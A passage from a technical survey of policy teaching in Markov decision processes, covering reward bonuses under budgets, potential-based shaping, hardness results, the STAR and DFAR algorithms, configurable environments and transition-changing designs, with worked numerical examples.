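Constraint 1 calculates the target policy's value to the agent, including bonuses. Constraint 2 sets the margin: the target action must lead somewhere better than any other action does, by at least $\varepsilon$. It compares actions only by where they lead because the reward in the current state is the same whatever the agent does. Checking single departures from the target is enough, because if none helps in any state, no combination of them does either. Constraint 3 adds up the bonuses the agent will collect, constraint 4 keeps that total within the budget $D_{\max}$, and constraint 5 rules out fines. The constraints are linear only because the target is fixed, which makes the probabilities $p_T$ known numbers.

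Zhang and Parkes often use the example of parents who want a child to come home from school without staying at the park. In a version small enough to solve by hand, the child can go from school to the park or home, and from the park can stay or go home. Each period in the park is worth 1 to the child, arriving home is worth 2 and ends the episode, and $\gamma$ is 0.7. Staying in the park forever is worth $1/(1-0.7) = 3.33$, so without an incentive the child goes to the park and stays there.

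The parents want the child to choose home in both places. With a bonus $\Delta$ for arriving home, home is worth $2 + \Delta$, and the park is worth $1 + 0.7(2+\Delta)$ to a child who then goes home. Constraint 2 becomes

$$0.3\,(2 + \Delta) - 1 \ge \varepsilon$$

With a margin of 0.05, the smallest bonus that works is 1.5. The child receives it one step after leaving school, so its discounted value is 1.05. With almost no margin, the bonus would be 1.33. The margin adds this much to the bonus because a child who stops at the park still collects the bonus, only a little later. A more patient child, with $\gamma = 0.9$, would need a bonus of 8.5 for the same margin.

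Constraint 5 also costs the parents a lot here. If they could fine the child 0.45 for each period in the park, home would be better than the park by the required 0.05. The child would then never go to the park, so the fine would cost nobody anything.

Even unlimited bonuses on states cannot make some policies strictly optimal. Suppose the parents would be happy for the child to spend one period in the park and then go home. The child would have to prefer the park to home when at school, but home to the park when at the park. Both decisions compare the same two states, so no set of bonuses on states can make both preferences strict. A bonus on an action can, and in this case any bonus above 0.93 for walking from the park to home is enough. Zhang and Parkes note that bonuses on state–action pairs can make any policy strictly optimal, though not necessarily within the budget.

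The designer may also care about the agent's actions in only some states. *Policy Teaching Through Reward Function Learning* (Zhang, Parkes and Chen, 2009) extends the method to targets that specify only part of the policy.

### Reward changes that alter nothing

Some bonuses leave the agent's behaviour exactly as it was, however large they are. Give each state a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and pay the agent

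$$F(s, a, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

for moving from $s$ to $s'$. This is potential-based shaping. Over an episode of $T$ steps, the payments add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t \big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

because every potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the final state has a potential of zero, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. The agent can't influence where it starts, so every policy's return changes by the same amount and their order stays the same. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, reviews this result and its extensions.

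In the park example, suppose the park has a potential of 5 and the other states have 0. The child gains 3.5 on entering the park. Leaving at the next step loses the child 5, which is discounted to 3.5. A child who never leaves loses 1.5 per period, which also adds up to 3.5 after discounting, so the net gain is zero in both cases.

*Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains why the condition on final states is needed. Each potential is normally subtracted at the next step, but an episode's last state has no next step. If the parents gave home a potential of 1.5, the child would keep it, and the shaping would be the same as the bonus from the linear program.

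Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that potential-based shaping is the only form of added reward guaranteed to preserve optimal policies without further assumptions about the MDP. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, recounts a well-known failure in which an agent learning to ride a bicycle to a goal rode in circles because it received a bonus for moving towards the goal but no matching penalty for moving away. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) shows that potential-based shaping remains the only form guaranteed to preserve optimal policies even with certain kinds of knowledge about the transitions.

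These results cover changes that are safe in any environment. In a known environment, many other bonuses also leave the agent's behavior unchanged because they are too small. For example, a bonus of 1 for arriving home isn't potential-based, but the child still stays in the park.

Pure shaping doesn't help a designer who wants to change an agent's behaviour, but it can change how fast the agent learns. Wiewiora (2011) proved that for several learning algorithms, shaping has the same effect on learning as starting the agent with different Q-value estimates.

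### Letting the designer choose the target

Usually the designer wants the best behaviour the budget allows, rather than one particular policy. Zhang and Parkes's *Value-Based Policy Teaching with Active Indirect Elicitation* (2008) proves that this problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in time polynomial in its size.

The proof starts from the knapsack problem, in which someone must choose the most valuable set of items that a bag of limited capacity can hold. Zhang and Parkes turn any such problem into an incentive problem:

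1. The agent walks past the items one at a time and takes or leaves each of them.
2. Taking item $i$ costs the agent its weight $c_i$ and gives the designer its value $v_i$. (The proof scales both numbers up to cancel the discounting.)
3. Without an incentive, the agent takes nothing. A bonus of $c_i$ is just enough to make it willing to take item $i$.
4. The designer's budget equals the capacity of the bag.

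The designer therefore does best by offering incentives for exactly the items in the best packing, so a fast method for every incentive problem would also solve every knapsack problem quickly. Suppose the budget is 10 and there are three items, with weights 6, 5 and 5 and values 9, 7 and 7. The first item has the best ratio of value to weight, but choosing it leaves only 4, which isn't enough for another. The designer does better to choose the other two, for a total value of 14 instead of 9.

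The designer's objective here doesn't subtract the bonuses. Zhang and Parkes show that the problem stays NP-hard if the objective does subtract them and spending is still limited. They left open the case with no limit.

To solve moderate cases exactly, they use a mixed-integer program, which is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. The variable $X_{sa}$ is 1 if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and 0 otherwise, and exactly one action per state gets a 1. Two constraints tie these variables to the agent's own interests:

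$$V_A(s) \ge Q_A(s,a), \qquad V_A(s) \le Q_A(s,a) + M(1 - X_{sa})$$

$M$ is a number larger than any possible difference between the two values. If $X_{sa} = 1$, the constraints force $V_A(s) = Q_A(s,a)$, so action $a$ must be one of the agent's best. If $X_{sa} = 0$, the second constraint has no effect. The same method calculates the designer's value and the payout for whichever policy the agent chooses. The solver can then search over bonuses and policies together.

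On a 2008 desktop computer, problems with 16 states took about 20 seconds and problems with 20 states took 4–7 minutes. That is much faster than checking all $5^{20}$ (about 95 trillion) policies of an agent with five actions, but the time still appeared to grow exponentially with the number of states. Faster computers would let this method handle some more states, but probably not thousands more.

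### What counts against the budget

Designers can budget rewards in several ways, and the choice affects which behaviour they can induce. Zhang and Parkes limit the expected payout, the amount the agent collects on average when it responds to the incentive. Ben-Porat, Mansour and colleagues (2024), in *Principal-Agent Reward Shaping in MDPs*, limit the sum of all bonuses on offer, including those the agent never collects. In *Sequential Contract Design for Budgeted Crowdsourcing* (2026), a principal hires agents one after another, and the actual payments must stay within the budget in every outcome.

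The table compares the three measures for some simple offers, without discounting.

| Offer | Sum of bonuses | Expected payout | Largest possible payout |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bonus of 1 in each of ten states, one of which the agent reaches at random | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| A bonus of 10 in a state that the agent reaches 10% of the time | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| A bonus of 1 in a state that the agent visits ten times | 1 | 10 | 10 |

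A shop that prints a fixed number of vouchers in advance faces something like the first limit. A large firm with many customers can mostly plan around the average payout, while a small one that can't borrow has to plan for the largest. Limiting the sum of bonuses seems the least natural of the three when an agent can collect the same bonus repeatedly, as in the last row.

A limit on actual payments also makes the designer plan ahead, because the money left for later agents depends on what earlier ones earned. *Sequential Contract Design for Budgeted Crowdsourcing* gives a polynomial-time method that achieves at least a sixteenth of the best possible value when each agent's work has a bounded number of possible outcomes. Even a guarantee this weak is impossible in some related problems. *Combinatorial Contract Design* (2025) describes a setting where several agents can each combine several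 actions and their combined work has diminishing returns. With a budget, no polynomial-time method can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best value in this setting, but if the rewards simply add up, such a method can get as close to the best value as desired.

### A worked example and the price of an action

Ben-Porat and colleagues illustrate the designer's choice with a two-step decision. The agent's options include these three paths:

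| Path | Agent's reward | Designer's reward | Bonus needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's default | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Compromise | 7 | 3.5 | 1 |
| The designer's favourite | 6 | 5 | 2 |

The designer's favourite path needs a bonus of 2 to match what the agent gets by default. With a budget of 1, the designer can induce only the compromise path, which raises the designer's reward from 2 to 3.5. Any larger budget below 2 leads to the same path. The bonus must go on the second step of the compromise path, because the default path shares the first step and the agent would collect a bonus there without changing course.

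The example is simple because each path has a fixed price. Ben-Porat and colleagues show that something similar holds for individual actions in environments without loops. If $\pi^A$ is the agent's default policy, the price of action $a$ in state $s$ is

$$c(s,a) = V^{\pi^A}(s) - Q^{\pi^A}(s,a)$$

which is what the agent would lose by taking $a$ once and then returning to its default. The cheapest way to induce a policy is to pay exactly this price for each of its actions. Each bonus makes the agent indifferent between the new action and its default, so the agent's total value in every state stays the same as with no incentive. The price of an early action therefore doesn't depend on which bonuses the designer offers later.

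A designer with an unlimited budget can offer the reward needed to induce every action in its preferred policy. A designer with a limited budget must choose which actions to reward, and this problem is still NP-hard. Ben-Porat and colleagues give fast approximate methods for two kinds of environment.

### STAR: environments shaped like trees

In a tree, each state has only one predecessor, so the agent can reach it by only one route, though chance may still decide which branch the agent ends up on. The problem would be easy without chance, because the designer would only need to compare the final states, but with it the designer has to spread the budget over branches that the agent may not reach. Ben-Porat and colleagues' knapsack proof uses a tree in which the agent reaches one of several items at random.

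Their algorithm for trees, STAR, divides the budget into small units and works backwards from the final states:

1. Calculate the price of every action in the current state and round it up to a whole number of units.
2. For each action and each possible budget, find the best way to divide the budget among the states that could come next.
3. For each possible budget, choose the action that gives the designer the most after paying its price.
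4. On reaching the start, trace the choices forward again to read off the bonuses.

If each of the three items from the knapsack example is reached with probability 1/3, STAR would compare ways of splitting a budget of 10 among them. Spending 6 on the first item gives the designer an average of 3, while spending 5 on each of the other two gives 4.67.

Rounding prices up wastes some of the budget. To make up for this, STAR needs a budget of $B(1+\alpha)$ to guarantee the designer at least the best value possible with $B$. Its running time is

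$$O\!\left(|A|\,|S|\,k\left(\frac{|S|}{\alpha}\right)^{3}\right)$$

where $k$ is the largest number of states that can follow any one state. Halving the extra budget multiplies this bound by 8, and doubling the number of states multiplies it by 16. This is far better than exponential growth, but could still be slow for a tree with many thousands of states.

### DFAR: environments without chance

STAR doesn't work if several routes lead to the same state, because each route might assign that state a different budget. If nothing is random, however, Ben-Porat and colleagues can use a simpler fact. The agent's policy then amounts to a single path, and the designer can afford a path exactly when

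$$V_A(\text{path}) \ge V_A(\text{default}) - B$$

The designer therefore needs to know only each path's total reward for the agent and total reward for the designer. The DFAR algorithm works backwards and keeps a list of these pairs for each state, discarding any pair that another matches or beats on both totals. In the worked example, it would keep (8, 2), (7, 3.5) and (6, 5), but discard (6.5, 3) because (7, 3.5) is higher on both. At the start state, DFAR picks the pair with the highest designer reward among those the budget can cover.

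There may be exponentially many paths, but the lists stay short if all rewards are multiples of some number $\varepsilon$. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a horizon of $H$ steps, a list holds at most about $2H/\varepsilon$ pairs. DFAR then finds the exact optimum in time

$$O\!\left(\frac{|S|\,|A|\,H}{\varepsilon} \log \frac{|A|\,H}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

if the environment has no loops. If it does, the designer can treat each state at each time step as a separate state, which multiplies the time by about $H$. For other rewards, DFAR first rounds them. With a budget of $B + H\varepsilon$, it then comes within $H\varepsilon$ of the best value possible with $B$. With five steps and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the error and the extra budget are each at most 0.05.

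Ben-Porat and colleagues tested DFAR on 10,000 random environments with five layers of ten states. With no budget, the designer's reward averaged 2.5, the expected total of five random rewards between 0 and 1, and it rose with the budget. DFAR came closer to the exact optimum as $\varepsilon$ fell. These tests confirm the theory, but the designer's and agent's rewards were independent, so the agent often had a near-best path that was also good for the designer. When their interests conflict, the same budget will usually raise the designer's reward by less.

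### Accepting any of several policies

A designer may not mind what the agent does as long as it avoids certain actions. Banihashem, Singla and colleagues (2022), in *Admissible Policy Teaching through Reward Design*, study a designer who lists the admissible actions in each state and accepts any policy that uses only those actions in the states it visits. The designer replaces the original reward $\bar r$ with a new reward $r$ and tries to minimise

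$$\lVert \bar r - r \rVert_2 - \lambda\, \rho^{\pi, \bar r}$$

The first term is the size of the change in rewards, measured as the square root of the sum of squared differences. The second term favors good performance under the original reward, where $\rho$ is the agent's average discounted reward per step and $\lambda$ sets the term's weight. The designer can lower rewards as well as raise them. "Cost" here means how much the rewards change. Earlier researchers used this measure of cost for attackers who tamper with an agent's rewards and want to go unnoticed.

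Accepting more policies can only make the cheapest solution cheaper, but it makes that solution harder to find. Banihashem and colleagues can force a single target efficiently, with an approximation guarantee. But the number of admissible policies may be exponential, and they prove that even an approximate answer is NP-hard to find. The result rules out guarantees within a factor of

$$\sqrt{(|S|\,|A|)^{1-p}}$$

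for any constant $p$ between 0 and 1, unless P = NP. That factor grows almost as fast as the square root of the number of state–action pairs.

The problem becomes easy if the agent's actions don't affect which state comes next, because the designer can then treat each state separately. Suppose that in one state the best admissible action earns 4, two forbidden actions earn 10 and 5, and the admissible action must earn at least 1 more than either forbidden one. The smallest sufficient change raises the admissible action's reward to 7.5, lowers the first forbidden action's reward to 6.5, and leaves the other at 5. The Euclidean distance between the old and new rewards is $\sqrt{3.5^2 + 3.5^2} \approx 4.95$. It would be 7 if the designer only raised the admissible action's reward, to 11. Splitting the change between two rewards gives a smaller distance because the differences are squared.

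For other environments, Banihashem and colleagues propose a local search called Constrain&Optimize. It starts with the admissible policy that performs best under the original reward and computes the reward change needed to force it. It then goes through the states this policy visits, beginning with those where the agent gives up the most by complying. In each state, it bans the policy's action and finds the best remaining policy. If the new policy improves the objective, the search continues from that policy. Otherwise, it tries the next state. It stops when no ban helps, so the result is never worse than the starting point.

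One baseline forces the best-performing admissible policy. The other, QGREEDY, keeps the agent's largest one-step sacrifice as small as possible. Lower scores are better.

| Environment | Best-performing admissible policy | QGREEDY | Constrain&Optimize |
|---|---|---|---|
| A path along a cliff edge | 1.59 | 3.93 | 1.59 |
| An action that an attacker may hijack | 14.96 | 5.00 | 3.82 |
| Grass that the designer wants to protect | 9.46 | 17.26 | 7.92 |

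On the cliff, QGREEDY chose a policy that moves back and forth between two squares near the start. This is safe and involves no large sacrifice at any one step, but the agent never reaches the goal. On the grass, Constrain&Optimize sent the agent to a different goal, where it earned less but the rewards needed smaller changes. The search did at least as well as both alternatives in all three environments, but these are small grids, and it is not guaranteed to find a near-optimal solution.

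### When the agent is indifferent

If a bonus makes an action exactly as good as the agent's best alternative, the agent has no reason to prefer either, so Ben-Porat and colleagues assume for their main results that it breaks ties in the designer's favour. In their worked example, a bonus of 1 makes the compromise path worth 8 to the agent, the same as the default. If the agent sticks with the default, the designer gets 2 instead of 3.5. A bonus of 0.99 doesn't change the agent's choice. Because the choice changes abruptly, a designer can't reliably find the right bonus by making small adjustments and watching for small improvements.

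The designer can fix this by offering a slightly larger bonus. Ben-Porat and colleagues prove that, in an environment without loops, if one of the tied policies is strictly best for the designer, an arbitrarily small addition to the total bonus is enough to make the agent choose it. They add a tiny bonus to each of that policy's actions, making each one larger than the sum of the tiny bonuses the agent could collect afterwards. An agent that leaves the policy at any point then loses more than it can regain. In the example, a bonus of 1.01 on the compromise path would be enough, but a designer with a budget of exactly 1 can't offer it and is left with the default.

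An arbitrarily small addition only breaks exact ties, so the designer still needs a larger margin if the agent is careless or the designer has slightly misjudged its rewards. Zhang and Parkes set this margin with $\varepsilon$ in their linear program and offer a similar constraint for the mixed-integer version. Banihashem and colleagues go a little further by requiring every deterministic policy within $\varepsilon$ of the agent's optimum to be admissible. As the park example shows, a margin can add substantially to the cost.

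### When the agent has the wrong model

All of these methods also assume that the agent knows how its actions affect the world. Take the salesperson from the previous section, whose effort costs them £10 and raises the chance of a sale from 40% to 80%. A bonus of £25 per sale is just enough to make the effort worthwhile. But if the salesperson believes that effort raises the chance only to 60%, they expect it to earn them only £5 more, and they won't make the effort. The owner would have to offer £50 per sale and would pay £40 on average instead of £20.

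Yılmaz, Villin and colleagues (2026), in *Contracting with an Agent Under Model Mismatch*, adapt the designer's calculation to this problem. The designer knows the true transition model $p$, the agent plans with a different model $\hat p$, and the designer promises a payment $b(s') \ge 0$ that depends on the next state. To induce action $a$ in state $s$ at the last step, the designer solves

$$\min_{b \ge 0} \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, b(s')$$

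subject to

$$\sum_{s'} \hat p(s' \mid s,a)\, b(s') - c(s,a) \;\ge\; \sum_{s'} \hat p(s' \mid s,a')\, b(s') - c(s,a') \quad \text{for every } a' \ne a$$

where $c$ is now the agent's cost of acting. The objective uses the true model because that determines what the designer will actually pay. The constraint uses the agent's model because that determines what the agent will do. The designer solves this for every action, picks the action with the highest return after payments, and repeats the process for earlier steps, adding the agent's expected future value to both sides of the constraint.

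An agent with mistaken beliefs can also cost less to motivate. Suppose the salesperson believes that effort gives a 20% chance of a record-breaking sale, when the true chance is 5%, and that there is no chance without effort. A £50 bonus for a record sale then seems worth £10 to the salesperson, just enough to justify the effort, but it costs the owner only £2.50 on average. The bonus is twice the original £25, but the expected payment is seven-eighths lower. The salesperson loses an average of £7.50 by making the effort.

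Yılmaz and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with five states, three actions and three steps. When the two models differed, the designer promised more but paid less than when they matched. The designer's return was higher, and the agent's true return was lower than the agent expected. The program attaches payments to outcomes whose likelihood the agent overestimates. Apart from whether a designer should do this, it may stop working. The simulated agents never revised their beliefs, but a real salesperson would eventually notice that the record bonus hardly ever arrives.

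The designer also needs to know what the agent believes. Yılmaz and colleagues give the designer a list of about 300 candidate models, with a probability for each. In each episode, the designer draws a candidate using these probabilities, offers the contract that would be best for that candidate, and updates the probabilities from the agent's actions. The resulting states don't reveal anything more about the agent's beliefs, because they follow the true model whatever the agent believes.

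Over 200 episodes of three steps each, the designer's estimate converged to the agent's model. With only one step per episode, the estimate in some trials converged partly to wrong models, because the agent rarely or never visited some of the states needed to distinguish the candidates. When the list of candidates didn't include the agent's model, the estimate didn't converge, but regret was lower when the candidates were closer to that model. Yılmaz and colleagues also found that small errors in the estimated model sometimes caused large losses for the designer. They don't yet have a theoretical bound on those losses.

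## Changing transitions for an agent whose preferences are known

A designer who can't change an agent's rewards may still be able to change what its actions lead to. *Cultivating Desired Behaviour* (Rabinovich, Dufton and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of a parent teaching a child to ride a bicycle. A promise of sweets may make the child try harder, but it doesn't improve the child's balance, so the parent fits stabilisers and gradually raises them. The parent's problem is much easier than the shopkeeper's because the parent and child both want the child to learn.

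### When the designer and the agent want the same thing

Metelli, Mutti and Restelli (2018), in *Configurable Markov Decision Processes*, study this cooperative version of the configurable MDP. The designer and the agent share one reward function, so the solution is the best pair of policy and configuration:

$$(\pi^*, p^*) \in \arg\max_{\pi \in \Pi,\; p \in P} V^{\pi,p}$$

where $\Pi$ is the set of policies the agent is able to follow. One of their examples is a driver who can change the car's tyres and engine settings as well as their own driving. The best configuration depends on $\Pi$, so a novice and a racing driver may need different cars.

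When the designer and the agent share a reward function, ties among the agent's best responses don't matter, because they are all worth the same to the designer. If the agent's best policy is unique, the designer can also ignore the agent's reaction when judging a very small adjustment, because the best achievable value changes at the same rate as it would if the policy stayed fixed. The shopkeeper can't ignore customers' reactions, because a slight change of layout may send them down a different aisle.

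A designer choosing among a few configurations can solve the MDP for each and keep the best. That is impossible when the settings are continuous, so Metelli and colleagues propose an algorithm that improves the policy and the configuration together.

### Safe Policy-Model Iteration

The algorithm, SPMI, starts from any policy $\pi$ and configuration $p$ and repeats four steps:

1. Calculate the value of each action and of each possible next state under the current pair.
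2. Choose a policy $\bar\pi$ to move towards, favouring actions with high values, and a configuration $\bar p$, favouring transitions to states with high values.
3. Decide how far to move towards each of them.
4. Update the policy to $\alpha\bar\pi + (1-\alpha)\pi$ and the configuration to $\beta\bar p + (1-\beta)p$.

It stops when neither change offers a worthwhile one-step gain. In step 3, the algorithm picks the $\alpha$ and $\beta$ that maximise a guaranteed improvement:

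$$V^{\pi',p'} - V^{\pi,p} \;\ge\; \frac{\mathbb{A}_\pi + \mathbb{A}_p}{1-\gamma} - \frac{\gamma\,\Delta Q\, D}{2(1-\gamma)^2}$$

Here $\mathbb{A}_\pi$ and $\mathbb{A}_p$ are the expected one-step gains from changing the policy and the configuration, and $\Delta Q$ is the difference between the highest and lowest Q-values. $D$ grows roughly with the square of the size of the changes. The penalty is there because the one-step gains are averages over the states the agent visits now, and a large change will take it to different states. Metelli and colleagues show that the best step always either leaves the policy or the configuration unchanged, or moves one of them all the way.

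The guarantee leads to very small steps. Suppose only the policy changes, with $\gamma = 0.9$, $\Delta Q = 2$, and a full move that gives a one-step gain of 0.05 and $D = 0.5$. The best $\alpha$ is then about 0.006, and the guaranteed improvement is only about 0.001. In the experiments, the steps started small and then grew roughly exponentially.

A search that never accepts a worse result can also get stuck below the best return. Suppose careful driving in a stable car earns 5, fast driving in a powerful car earns 8, and either mismatch earns 0. Starting from the careful driver in the stable car, any small change to the driving or the car lowers the return, so SPMI stays at 5. Checking each car separately would find the combination that earns 8. Metelli and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and argue that the caution is valuable where a bad trial could damage machinery.

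Their simulations suggest that configuring the environment is worthwhile, but the benefit of doing it while the agent learns its policy varies. In one simulation, a student learns the values of letters from statements such as "A + C = 3", and the designer chooses how many letters each statement contains. Optimising both the student's policy and the statements gave a higher return than optimising either alone. In a driving simulation, SPMI set the car's high-speed stability to its maximum while the driver was learning, then moved to an intermediate setting. Learning to drive first and adjusting the car afterwards did almost as well on that track. SPMI also has to be given the available transition models in advance, and it can only use intermediate settings if they exist, as they may for an engine but not for a choice between two shop shelf layouts.

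In this model, the designer sets the configuration once, at the start of an episode. In *Learn to Change the World*, Lu, Hassibi and colleagues (2025) add an upper-level MDP whose actions reconfigure the transitions of a lower-level one, so the configuration can change over time. *Environment Parameter Gradient Theorem for Co-Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a design as a list of numbers that affect both transitions and costs, and minimises the expected total cost over the design and the policy together. In operations research, *Markov Decision Process Design* (2023) includes the cost of the design itself. A planner first makes design decisions, some of which must be whole numbers, and then runs the resulting system at the lowest expected cost. The design affects the operating costs but not the transitions.

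### What transitions can do when interests differ

Suppose the designer wants the agent to follow a target policy that it wouldn't choose by itself. In some state, the unwanted action gives the agent a reward of 3 and the wanted action gives 0. Each action leads either to a good state, worth 2 to the agent from then on, or to a bad state, worth 0. The discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9. By changing transitions, the designer can at most make the wanted action always lead to the good state and the unwanted action to the bad one. The wanted action then leads to $0.9 \times 2 = 1.8$ more in discounted future value, which is less than the reward of 3 the agent would give up, so the agent still takes the unwanted action.

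If the unwanted action pays only 1, transitions can be enough. Let $x$ and $y$ be the probabilities that the wanted and unwanted actions lead to the good state. The agent prefers the wanted action if

$$0.9 \times 2 \times (x - y) > 1$$

so $x$ must be higher than $y$ by at least 0.56. For example, $x$ could be 0.80 and $y$ 0.24. To give the wanted action a margin of 0.2 as well, the difference would have to be 0.67.

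Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues posed the general version of this problem in *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning* (2020) and their extended paper, *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks* (2020). They present it as a security threat in which an attacker tampers with an agent's training, but the mathematics is the same for a designer who is entitled to change the environment.

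### Checking a target one state at a time

Rakhsha and colleagues give each policy a score $\rho$, its average reward per step, with earlier steps counting for more if the agent discounts. The target policy $\pi_T$ must beat every other deterministic policy by a margin $\varepsilon$. There are $|A|^{|S|} - 1$ of those, far too many to check. Checking single departures from the target was enough for the linear program in the previous section, and Rakhsha and colleagues prove that it is enough here too. They call the policies that differ from the target in exactly one state its neighbours. If $\pi_T\{s;a\}$ is the neighbour that takes action $a$ in state $s$, the condition is

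$$\rho(\pi_T) \ge \rho(\pi_T\{s;a\}) + \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } s \text{ and every } a \ne \pi_T(s)$$

This is $|S|(|A|-1)$ comparisons. With 20 states and five actions, the designer makes 80 comparisons instead of about 95 trillion.

To see why this works, we can switch any rival policy to the target's actions one state at a time. If no neighbour scores higher than the target, the target is optimal, and there is always some state where switching doesn't lower the rival's score. The last policy before the target is a neighbour, and it scores at least as much as the original rival. So if every neighbour scores at least $\varepsilon$ less than the target, every rival does too.

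The result requires that every policy visit every state. If the agent never reached some state, its choice there wouldn't affect its score, so the target couldn't outscore a neighbour that differs only in that state. Rarely visited states cause a milder form of this problem, because a neighbour's shortfall in score equals its shortfall in Q-value in the changed state multiplied by the share of time it spends there. If the required margin $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 and the neighbour spends 5% of its time in that state, the unwanted action's Q-value must be at least 2 below the target action's. A designer who requires the same margin everywhere may therefore have to make large changes in states the agent rarely visits.

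The same relationship tells the designer how much has to change. The amount by which an unwanted action's Q-value must fall, relative to the target action's, is

$$\chi_\varepsilon(s,a) = \max\left\{0,\; \frac{\rho(\pi_T\{s;a\}) - \rho(\pi_T) + \varepsilon}{\mu(s)}\right\}$$

where $\mu(s)$ is the share of time the neighbour spends in $s$.

### The cost of changing rewards and transitions together

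A designer who can change both rewards and transitions needs a common measure of cost. Rakhsha and colleagues use

$$\left( \sum_{s,a} \Big( C_r\, \big|r'(s,a) - r(s,a)\big| + C_p \sum_{s'} \big|p'(s' \mid s,a) - p(s' \mid s,a)\big| \Big)^{m} \right)^{1/m}$$

where $r'$ and $p'$ are the new rewards and transitions, and $C_r$ and $C_p$ are the prices of changing each. With $m = 1$ the costs simply add up. As $m$ grows, the largest change to any one state–action pair dominates. Moving a probability of 0.3 from one next state to another costs $0.6\,C_p$, because one entry falls by 0.3 and another rises by 0.3.

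Their upper bound comes from a design that leaves the target's own actions alone and makes the others worse. For each unwanted action, the designer sorts the possible next states by their value under the target policy. It then moves probability from the best of these to the worst state of all, for as long as this is cheaper than cutting the reward and doesn't lower the Q-value more than necessary. Moving probability away from a state is cheaper than cutting the reward if

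$$\gamma\, C_r\, (\text{value of that state} - \text{value of the worst state}) > 2\,C_p$$

A cut in the action's reward supplies the rest. If the moves change the probabilities by $G(s,a)$ in total and lower the Q-value by $F(s,a)$, then Rakhsha and colleagues show that the cost of the best design satisfies

$$\frac{1-\gamma+\gamma\delta\omega}{2/C_r + \gamma\,\mathrm{sp}(V)/C_p}\, \max_{s,a}\chi_0(s,a) \;\le\; \text{cost} \;\le\; \left(\sum_{s,a} \Big[C_p\, G(s,a) + C_r\big(\chi_\beta(s,a) - F(s,a)\big)\Big]^m\right)^{1/m}$$

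In the lower bound, $\mathrm{sp}(V)$ is the gap between the most and least valuable states. The designer must keep at least a fraction $\delta$ of every original transition probability, so that the agent can still reach every state. The number $\omega$ measures how much the next-state distributions of different actions overlap. The lower bound rises with the target's largest initial disadvantage. It falls when changes carry a small penalty or when states differ a lot in value, because moving probability between states then has more effect. The upper bound uses a somewhat larger margin, $\beta$, because changing the transitions also changes how often the agent visits each state.

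The example with a reward of 3 shows how the two kinds of change combine. Suppose both actions currently lead to the good state half the time and the designer can't change what the two next states are worth. Let $C_r = 3$ and $C_p = 1$, the prices in Rakhsha and colleagues' experiments, and let costs add up. Each of these designs makes the two actions equally good for the agent:

| Design | Cost of transitions | Cost of rewards | Total |
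|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the unwanted action's reward by 3 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Make the unwanted action always lead to the bad state, and cut its reward by 2.1 | 1 | 6.3 | 7.3 |
| Also make the wanted action always lead to the good state, and cut the unwanted action's reward by only 1.2 | 2 | 3.6 | 5.6 |

The middle row is the design behind the upper bound. The last row needs a smaller change because it also improves the wanted action. With these numbers and a very small $\delta$, the lower bound is only about 0.12, so the two bounds are too far apart to help a designer decide how large a change to plan for. They are more useful for showing which features of the environment make a target require large changes.

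### Why transitions are harder to design than rewards

If the designer changes only rewards, the transitions stay fixed, and so does the share of time each policy spends in each state. A policy's score is then a weighted sum of rewards with known weights. The requirement that the target policy outscore each neighbouring policy is therefore a linear constraint. The function the designer minimizes is convex, so any local minimum is global. A solution always exists, because the designer can keep lowering the rewards for unwanted actions until the target policy scores highest.

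When the designer changes transitions, the shares of time change too, and the constraints multiply one unknown by another. The set of working designs may then not be convex, so a blend of two working designs can fail. Suppose an unwanted route passes through two gates that open independently, and the agent will take it if both are open more than 25% of the time. Leaving one gate always open and opening the other 20% of the time deters the agent, whichever gate is restricted. But the average of these two designs opens each gate 60% of the time, so both are open 36% of the time and the agent takes the route.

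The problem may also have no solution. Transitions determine which rewards the agent gets and how often, so if no two rewards differ by more than the required margin, changing the transitions cannot produce it. In a chain of four states, Rakhsha and colleagues could not find a transition-only design for margins above 0.85 when the agent maximised its average reward. With a discount factor of 0.99, the limit was 0.75.

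They also give a condition that guarantees a solution, based on designs that send unwanted actions towards the least valuable state, which acts as a sink. For each unwanted action that needs to become worse, the designer adds the target action's advantage in immediate reward (which may be negative) to how much better the target action's expected next state is than the sink. The total must exceed a threshold that rises with the margin and with the time needed to get from one state to another. A designer can sometimes succeed without meeting this condition. For example, if the unwanted action gives a reward of 1 and both actions lead to the good state half the time, worsening the unwanted action closes only 0.9 of the gap, but improving the target action as well closes the rest.

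The problem becomes convex again if the designer promises not to touch the target's own actions. The value of every state under the target policy is then known in advance, and the designer can solve a separate small problem for each unwanted action in each state. This is often more expensive than changing everything, but much faster to compute, as Rakhsha and colleagues found when they lengthened the chain:

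| What the designer may change | 4 states | 20 states | 100 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards only | 0.01 s | 0.04 s | 0.61 s |
| Rewards and transitions, but not for the target's actions | 0.06 s | 0.22 s | 1.27 s |
| Transitions only | 3.09 s | 14.98 s | 126.97 s |
| Rewards and transitions | 8.35 s | 42.45 s | 273.20 s |

The times in the last two rows are for approximate solutions. Leaving the target's actions alone has another advantage when the agent is still learning, because the designer interferes less and less as the agent settles on the target.

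### Behaviour cultivation

Rabinovich and colleagues had studied transition changes ten years earlier, under the name "behaviour cultivation". In their setting, a designer can change the environment between rounds of the agent's learning, and wants to keep both these changes and the agent's departures from the target policy small. They measure the two together with the Kullback–Leibler rate, which compares the actual process with an ideal one in which the agent follows the target policy in the original environment.

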